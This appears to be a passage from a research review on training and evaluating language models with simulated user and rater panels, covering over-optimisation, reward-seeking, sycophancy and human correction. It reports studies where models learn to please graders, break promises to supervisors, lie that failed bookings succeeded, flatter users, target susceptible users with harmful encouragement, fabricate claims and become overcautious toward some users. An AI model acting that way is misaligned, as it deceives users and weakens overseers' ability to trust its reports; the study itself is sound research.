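| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fitted simulator, unused in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

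In tests with the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, about 20 points above the untrained one. But people could tell the two apart, and in tests with people only one of them beat the untrained assistant. A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would have seen a large improvement that people did not see.

Swapping the simulator exposed much of the problem without any human raters. The same test could work for panels, using simulated raters that weren't used in training to score the finished model. But the new raters would have to make different mistakes from the old ones, and using a model from another company doesn't guarantee that.

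The role-play-trained assistant's reward rose, but people's preference for it did not change. Because it was no worse than the untrained assistant, this isn't the full curve that Gao and colleagues described. Participants often praised the role-play-trained assistant's thoroughness and polish but found it stiff and too reliant on bullet points. They more often described the other trained assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long.

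### Personas and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues tested the other simulators only with automatic judges. They used WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three LLM judges not used in training marked which checklist items each reply satisfied.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
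|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fitted to real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Personas improved on basic role-play, but they added little to what real opening messages achieved. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real opening messages 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The fitted simulator still clearly led both.

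A larger model improved the fitted simulator but not the role-playing one. Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Assistants trained with persona role-play won 61.3% when the original model played the user, and 60.0% and 63.3% when newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters did. Both differences from the original could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without writing more like a real user.

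These results probably overstate the fitted simulators' advantage somewhat, because WildBench also comes from WildChat users. The human test didn't have this bias and its results went in the same direction, but it covered only writing tasks and one kind of role-play. The difference between the simulators was largest on open-ended requests. On creative writing, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator satisfied a share of checklist items 12.9 percentage points higher than the one trained with basic role-play, while maths and coding showed no clear difference.

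The experiment is another reason to prefer models fitted to real behaviour for rater panels. It is weaker evidence about model size, because larger models did better in the Pew test even when they relied on prompts.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with real people to find out what the simulators get wrong. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses simulated customers.

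The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all the necessary information at once, cooperated more than people did, and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

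The ratings are the part of the study most similar to a rater panel. After each conversation, people rated things such as the agent's efficiency and whether they would use it again. Simulated users consistently gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall quality by 18%.

Simulated users would harm training if they were too lenient towards mistakes, but not if they gave every answer an extra point. Suppose real users would take two points off for a wrong refund and simulated users take off only half a point. A reply with the wrong refund but a friendlier tone could then outscore a correct one, although it would annoy real users.

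Fitting a simulator to real users did not guarantee a good match here. UserLM-8B, which was trained on the user side of WildChat conversations, scored 62.0, while an ordinary Qwen model of similar size scored 69.5. The likely reason, according to Suh and colleagues, is that customer-service conversations have long instructions and fixed goals, unlike most chats in WildChat. Fitted rater models might also match people poorly on kinds of answers that people never rated. The human participants were playing assigned roles, so the study may understate how much simulators differ from customers with real problems.

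### Exploiting a predictable simulator

A model can also learn to exploit a simulator's habits. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter customer-service agent, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the customers. They ran the training twice, once with the simulator at a temperature of 0.1, so it responded in nearly the same way each time, and once at 1.0, so its wording varied much more.

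In training, the agent with the predictable customers earned higher rewards and improved faster than the agent with the more varied customers. It also kept performing well in tests where DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers. But when GPT-4.1 played them, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with more varied customers stayed stable or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

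The reward depended on whether software found that the agent had made the right changes to a database, not on the simulator's approval. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or more helpful replies from DeepSeek. Even a reliable check of the result can therefore reward bad habits if reaching that result depends on a simulated person.

It is less clear that a higher temperature would help a rater panel, because averaging the scores removes most of the random variation. Varied replies, by contrast, put the agent in different situations, so it has to learn behaviour that works in all of them. The researchers call temperature an initial step and suggest using different underlying models, more varied personas and less perfect users. They tested the agents only on simulated customers, so the effect on real ones is unknown.

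### Learning to please the grader

In the examples so far, a model can learn high-scoring behaviour without having any concept of reward. A capable model may instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a model aiming for a high score and one aiming to help the user behave identically whenever the most helpful response also scores highest.

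The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If f is the coding style, G is the grader and D is the users or developers, the measure is

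$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is how often a copy uses style f, and ¬f means a preference for the alternative. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it identified the right target each time.

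They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

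This is strong evidence that what the grader rewarded influenced the late version's behavior in that situation, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has the same effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

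### Whether variety makes this better or worse

More varied training helped in *LOGIGEN*, but Højmark and colleagues argue that it isn't a sufficient remedy. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well however many tasks it faces, so training doesn't favour a model whose goal is to help.

Variety in training could even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to prevail over other strategies.

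Suppose training has 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. About 100 of those steps reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task, while all 10,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. If there were only one kind of task, all 10,000 steps would reinforce the trick too. Trying to serve the user well is also useful on every task, so variety discourages narrow tricks but doesn't determine whether the model learns helpfulness or reward-seeking.

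If 1,000 simulated raters judge every answer and a fixed rule combines their scores, the model is trained on a single reward function. Adding another 1,000 raters changes that function but doesn't create any new tasks, so the prediction about varied environments doesn't directly apply to a varied panel.

Drawing a different jury for each request makes little difference if the model's input doesn't identify the jurors. Suppose the reward is the average score of 30 raters drawn at random from the 1,000. Over many requests, the differences between juries average out, and the model learns to give responses that score well across the whole pool. With rules such as the worst-group score, the differences don't average out as neatly, but the model still can't tailor its responses to a particular jury.

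When the trained model receives a description of the persona that will judge it, as in PB-GRPO, it can earn a higher reward by tailoring its answers to each persona. Developers of personalised assistants intend this, provided that the personas are accurate. If the personas exaggerate how easily women take offence, as the models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* did, the assistant could learn to be overcautious whenever the user seems to be a woman.

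## When winning the audience's approval costs honesty

A panel that predicts people's choices perfectly can still reward bad answers, because people sometimes approve of text that misleads them. Suppose two sales pitches for a phone case differ only in that one says the case is silicone, a detail the seller never gave. If 60% of real shoppers would pick the silicone pitch, an accurate panel predicts 60%, and training on that prediction makes the model invent materials more often. Making the panel more accurate wouldn't help, because this problem, unlike over-optimisation, doesn't depend on the panel's mistakes.

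The evidence comes partly from real chatbot users and partly from models trained on the approval of simulated audiences.

### What people like and what serves them

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that challenged them, and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and explained their own thinking in more depth. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

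*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) also reports on a Stanford study of 2,405 people, published in *Science*. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of possible belief distortion made up 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude endorsed what the user already thought. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

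Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. A rating given when the draft appears comes too early to reflect that regret, so an accurate prediction of the rating won't reflect it either.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

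The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not separate the changes' effects, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and followed the users' reactions. A simulated panel that predicted those reactions perfectly would have supported the same decision.

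In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the training and the model's standing instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, because removing sycophancy completely would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before each release, and that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when users' ratings were good.

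### Predicting hearts accurately

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on predictions of real users' approval. As their sign of approval, they used the heart that people can put on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which about one reply in 1,000 gets. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

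The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They varied the weight on hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Replies that got a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | −4% | 2.0% |
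| 0.3 | 0.128% | −16% | 2.8% |

After training, real people gave more hearts, 28 more per 100,000 replies at the highest weight. But helpfulness fell, as scored by a reward model fitted to expert annotators' choices. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, and in one example it did so to a user who had just said hello. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

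The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so raising their share of replies by two percentage points would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the model's more cheerful tone. Cheerfulness is harmless in itself, but a good predictor of approval can still be a poor guide to usefulness.

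### Simulated users who reward lies

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the results could be much worse. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking software returns an error that only the assistant can see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In other tasks, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

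The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful replies could earn good ratings, and they tested no real users, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often real ratings would lead to such behaviour. The most important result came from a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. It identified them using background information about their character, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

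Averaging ratings over all users offers little protection if the model can tell which users are susceptible. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by one point among the 2% who are susceptible and lowers it by one point among everyone else. A model that gives the reply to everyone loses 0.96 points on average, but a model that gives it only to susceptible users gains 0.02. A model that can't tell who will judge it can learn only the tricks that work on most raters, as Williams and colleagues point out about paid annotators.

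Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the harmful models about the same scores as the original model. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o later showed a milder form of the problem when its reward included ratings from real users.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on votes from something very close to a simulated rater panel. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasive text that stayed true to the source.

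Training had three steps:

1. The model writes two versions of a text.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 personas. Each persona reads both versions, writes down some thoughts and picks the one it would buy, vote for or like.
3. The model learns to imitate the version with more votes.

El and Zou call this method rejection fine-tuning (RFT). A second method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict what each persona thought. El and Zou applied both methods to two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The personas were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They saw only the two finished texts, so they could not check claims against the source.

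The next table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version in front of the simulated audience.

| Task | Qwen, RFT | Qwen, TFB | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of harm. For sales, it looked for pitches that might be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. El and Zou count any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source as disinformation. They treat charged phrases such as "take back" as populism, though these aren't necessarily dishonest.

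| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen, RFT | Qwen, TFB | Llama before | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
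| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Eighteen of the 20 rates rose after training. Many of the absolute increases are small, even where the relative increases are large. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% with RFT, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled with TFB. One of these posts changed the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80.

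Approval and harm didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts won more votes after training, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation after RFT but won hardly any more votes.

The paper's abstract describes a closer link between gains and harms than its tables support, because two of its three pairings combine results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from Llama with RFT, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from Llama with TFB, where the gain was 5.9 points. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain from Llama with TFB and increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, both from Qwen with RFT, where the gain was 2.4 points. The social media figures come from a single run. All three gains are percentage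 points above an even split of the comparisons, so the 6.3% figure doesn't mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

### What the human test adds

El and Zou also showed sales pitches to real people, who chose between texts by the untrained Llama and the version trained with TFB. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience, made up of film characters played by GPT-4o-mini, chose it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation apparently predicted the size of the improvement very well.

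The test involved 38 people and only 49 pairs of pitches, so the 925 choices are less informative than 925 independent ones. Participants chose only which description would make them more likely to buy the product. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, 49 pitches would contain one or two such cases, so most of the preference must have come from something else, such as better writing. The result is good evidence that training for simulated approval can also win approval from real people, but it doesn't show that deception caused their preference.

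### Objections to the simulated experiments

Some of the changes in El and Zou's harm rates may be noise. They repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The audience doesn't affect the untrained models' output, so their harm rates should be about the same in both experiments. But untrained Llama's rate of disinformation on social media was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second. A change of one or two percentage points after training could therefore be due to chance.

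With the second audience, 13 of the 20 harm rates rose, compared with 18 with the first. Misrepresentation (exaggerated sales claims) and populist language increased again for both models. Disinformation in elections was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that training on approval causes harm is therefore strongest for the first two harms and weaker for the rest.

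The experiment also lacks a control model trained to imitate randomly chosen drafts. Without one, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the audience's votes and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

One fair objection is that a language model, GPT-4o, measured the harm. El and Zou checked 20 texts by hand for each of the five questions. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 18 of 20 texts for four questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This accuracy is reasonable, but 20 texts are too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be enough to produce all of untrained Qwen's apparent misrepresentation. False alarms would explain an increase after training only if the trained models' style triggered more of them.

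The models were also small. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini too and found gains in sales, but they reported no harm rates for it, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task. A more capable model might more reliably follow the instruction to stay faithful, or mislead people in ways that are harder to detect. The GPT-4o episode suggests that size alone doesn't prevent sycophancy.

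Finally, the tasks are competitive. A sales pitch is meant to win a sale, whereas a question about how to fix a tap gives the model little reason to mislead. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary assistants, though the booking task shows that they too can gain approval by lying when something has gone wrong.

### Checking facts outside the panel

The most direct remedy is to have a checker outside the panel deduct points for dishonesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this and several alternatives. Small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger Qwen model played a juror. The reward was mainly the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could compare every claim against it.

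When the model faced a sceptical juror and had no penalty for dishonesty, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not favour them.

Telling the model which tactics to avoid helped a little at first, and showing it examples of honest persuasion helped more. Both effects faded during training. The model also learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly when trained to, but it went on using forbidden tactics about as often as before.

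Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic the checker found. After 200 training steps, forbidden tactics per trial had fallen by more than half. But the prosecutors became only about 27% more persuasive, compared with at least 75% when training rewarded persuasion alone. The best results came from combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model.

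The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One possible reason is that six fabrications in a trial cost no more than one. Another is that a penalty only puts a price on lying. If a false claim gains g points of approval, the penalty is λ, and the checker catches the claim with probability d, lying still pays whenever

$$g > d\lambda$$

With a penalty of 0.3 and a checker that catches half of all false claims, a lie increases the expected reward if it raises the juror's probability by more than 0.15. A higher penalty helps, but it also punishes honest text more when the checker wrongly flags it. In this experiment, the same Qwen model was both juror and checker, so it could miss the same false claims in both roles.

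An alternative is to set a minimum standard that no amount of approval can offset. Supernotes, for example, filters out drafts with unsupported links before choosing the one with the highest predicted approval. Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, but they didn't test this.

Filters can also push a model towards harmful behaviour they don't cover. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

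Another option is to give the simulated raters the facts that users lack. A rater who can see the booking error has no reason to reward a false confirmation, and one who has read the product description can mark down an invented claim about silicone. But this panel predicts what people would think if they were better informed, and those predictions can't be checked against ordinary ratings. Many questions also have no source text or error message to show the raters.

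### Requiring approval from opposing groups

A bridging score, or a rule that uses the lowest group average, would stop a model from winning by pleasing one group of raters at another's expense. El and Zou used a simple majority, so their results don't show how well either method would work. An invented example with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters shows where they could help.

| Text | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Lower of the two |
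|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain campaign statement | 45% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Attack on the "radical left" | 15% | 90% | 52.5% | 15% |
| Accurate sales pitch | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pitch with an invented material | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the reward is the average of the two groups' approval rates, training favours the attack over the plain statement, but if it is the lower of the two rates, training favours the plain statement by a wide margin. The invented material wins under both rules because neither group knows that it is false. Disagreement between groups can expose a falsehood only if at least one group has the knowledge or the motive to object.

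The choice of groups therefore matters as much as the rule. Left-wing and right-wing users may both enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel with their partner, so a panel divided by politics would approve of the flattery. The partner is the person most likely to object, but a panel made up only of users would leave the partner out.

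## What real people still have to do

Developers can't tell from a panel's scores that it has left out the partner, or that it misjudges the people it does include. They need real people to find such errors, and somebody has to decide how much power the panel gets. The evidence on correcting and checking panels comes mostly from surveys, LLM judges, and ratings of emails and comments, while the evidence on human authority comes from Community Notes.

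### Correcting a panel with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real judgements to correct an estimate made from many predictions. Suppose a panel scores 10,000 of a model's answers and predicts that older users would approve of 70% of them. The developer picks 100 of these answers at random and shows each to a different older user. The users approve of 58 answers, but the panel had predicted 66 approvals for the same 100. The panel's prediction was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 62%.

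If f is a prediction, y is a real judgement, and there are N predictions and n real judgements, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i) = 70\% + (58\% - 66\%) = 62\%$$

The uncorrected 58% is probably slightly too low because, judging by the panel's predictions, the 100 answers were a little worse than average. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly biased, as Wei and Zhu explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026). This holds only if the people and answers in the sample represent the whole population of interest.

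Good predictions also make the estimate more precise. If they explain a share R² of the variation in people's judgements, n real judgements give about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) would without predictions. With an R² of 0.2, 100 judgements are as informative as 125. But language models usually add less than that. Across 83 survey measures of opinions and health, Wei and Zhu found that the best language model predictions increased the effective sample size by only about 3% on average. Statistical models trained on other people's answers increased it by about 7–12%.

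Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. To prevent this, developers can multiply every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 60%, and a λ of 0 gives 58%, the same as the human answers alone.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a diet survey and two opinion questions. The simulated estimates were off by 35–86% on average, depending on the simulation method. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the error to 3–5%. However, the best λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, and adding the simulations made the 100 real answers only as useful as 101–107 on average, so nearly all the improvement came from the real answers.

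*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias could simply use that data alone. For measuring opinion, they often could. Training is different because the panel has to score huge numbers of new answers that no person will read.

### Corrections that affect training

If the reward is the panel's mean score, subtracting the same number from every score has no effect on training. A correction changes which answers training favours only if it differs between kinds of answers. Suppose the panel overrates flattering answers by 15 points and plain ones by 5, and half of the answers are flattering. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from every score leaves flattering answers with the same unfair 10-point advantage. Estimating the error separately for each kind of answer and subtracting it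 removes that advantage.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies a similar idea to many groups of comparisons at once. The method adjusts a judge's probabilities so that when the judge gives a 70% chance that people prefer the first of two answers, about 70% of people do, both overall and within each group. One group might contain all the comparisons in which the first answer is much longer. The method can correct only biases that the chosen groups capture, so somebody still has to suspect that length or flattery biases the judge.

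Ding and colleagues also used human labels to correct the simulated labels in their training data. The correction made little difference for the average persona but improved results for the personas the model served worst.

### How the sample grows with the number of groups

Applying a single correction to everyone can increase the error for some groups. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues found that it reduced the error for six of the seven groups they checked, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but raised it for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

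Each group needs its own sample of real people. If half of a group approves of a model's answers, 96 people are enough to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ten separate groups need 960 people, or about 3,840 if the margin is 5 points. Sampling every combination of two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three levels of education means sampling 120 groups, which takes 11,520 people even at the 10-point margin.

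*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and never fewer than 15. At 30 people per combination, the 120 combinations would require 3,600 people, and the developer may not be able to find them all. Getting 30 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population takes about 1,500 random recruits.

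Correcting for sex and age separately takes fewer human raters than correcting for each combination of the two, because one older woman counts towards both samples. But it can miss an error that affects only older women. Developers also can't keep adding groups as more data arrive and expect the same guarantees. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the data into strata and states that its method requires a fixed number of them.

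### Keeping some people out of training

A panel will look more accurate on judgements that its developers used to improve it than on new ones. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning an LLM judge on one set of human labels and estimating its errors on another. Even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at a few of its disagreements with the second set biases that estimate. The second set should probably be the larger one. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

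A judge that agrees closely with people can still be unreliable for comparing two models. Arawjo constructed an example in which new instructions made an assistant's writing plainer and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favoured long answers and found no difference, even though its agreement with human labels was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A bias towards length does little harm when long and short answers are mixed, but it can determine the result when one model writes shorter answers than the other. Training creates the same problem because it changes the model's answers in whatever direction the panel rewards.

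The most direct test is to show pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from an earlier version, to people who had no part in training. If the panel predicts that the current version wins 60% of the time but people choose it only 45% of the time, the developer should stop training and go back to the earlier version. The developer needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a 45% win rate from an even split.

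People can check only a few stages of a long run. Simulated raters kept out of training, like one simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment, can check every stage. If their scores stop rising while the training panel's keep rising, it is time to ask real people. Scores that rise together are less informative, because the two sets of raters may share an error.

Human ratings also become less reliable when a developer keeps testing on the same people. If a developer tests 20 versions on them and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly luck. A separate group of people should judge only the final model.

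For chatbots, the test should cover whole conversations. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on how far results with a simulated user can differ from results with a real one. If the simulator's error is the same at every turn, the limit is proportional to T(T + 1)/2 for a conversation of T turns, so it is nearly four times as high for ten turns as for five. This is a worst case, but it means a simulator that seems accurate for one reply may be misleading over a long conversation.

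### Changing opinions and choosing whom to ask

A panel can also go out of date. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (Agnew et al., 2024) describes value lock-in, in which a model keeps expressing the attitudes of the period its training data came from. For example, a model trained on pre-2018 data would not predict how social media users' privacy concerns changed after March of that year. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that language models perform worse on periods missing from their training data.

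Repeating the human sample can reveal such changes. Suppose the correction for older users moves from −8 to −15 points within a year. Either opinions have changed or the trained model now writes answers that the panel judges less accurately. Asking new people about some of the old answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Developers with a limited budget need to know where human answers are most useful. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) derives a rule for how many people should answer each survey question. If all questions are equally important and cost the same, the number of people for each should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the best use of the model's predictions. A question with four times as much remaining variance as another should get twice as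 many people.

On two large surveys, this rule and the correction together reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with an equal split and no model. Most of the gain came from choosing which questions to ask more people, since the correction alone, with an equal split, reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. For 66 of the 201 questions, the best weight on the model's predictions was zero. The remaining variance was very stable between survey waves, so old surveys can show which questions to ask people again, even if opinions have changed.

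Ding and colleagues studied the choice of people as well as questions. Their method repeatedly picks the comparison for which a human label is worth most, with a value proportional to

$$s_{ij}\; w_i\; (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error in the simulated label for persona i on comparison j, and $w_i$ is the priority the developer gives that persona. $U_i$ measures how accurately the labels already represent the persona, and ε is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. With ρ = −5, correcting an error of a given size is worth about twice as much for a persona with an accuracy of 0.75 as for one with 0.90.

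Having people label the comparisons the simulator was least certain about instead recovered only 40–49% of the performance lost to simulated labels, little more than half as much as this method. The choice of which personas to prioritize mattered much less. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas could direct more than a third of the human labels to them, but in the two persona collections where the researchers compared four settings after training, the results differed by at most 0.13 percentage points.

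The method estimates the simulator's errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with the average prediction of three other language models. This is a serious weakness because, if all four models misjudge a group in the same way, the estimated error will be small and the method will allocate few human labels to that group.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) avoids this by using real people's ratings to learn where a model goes wrong. The method starts with ratings from a random sample of people, then collects more from the groups with the largest predicted errors. In a test with GPT-5.2 on the politeness of emails, people aged 50 and over were the hardest to predict. The method collected an average of 12.2 ratings from them instead of 9.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points.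 The average error across age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points, because the other groups supplied fewer ratings. Whatever method developers use, they should spend part of the budget on people chosen at random, since that is the only way to find errors that no model predicts.

### Who has the last word

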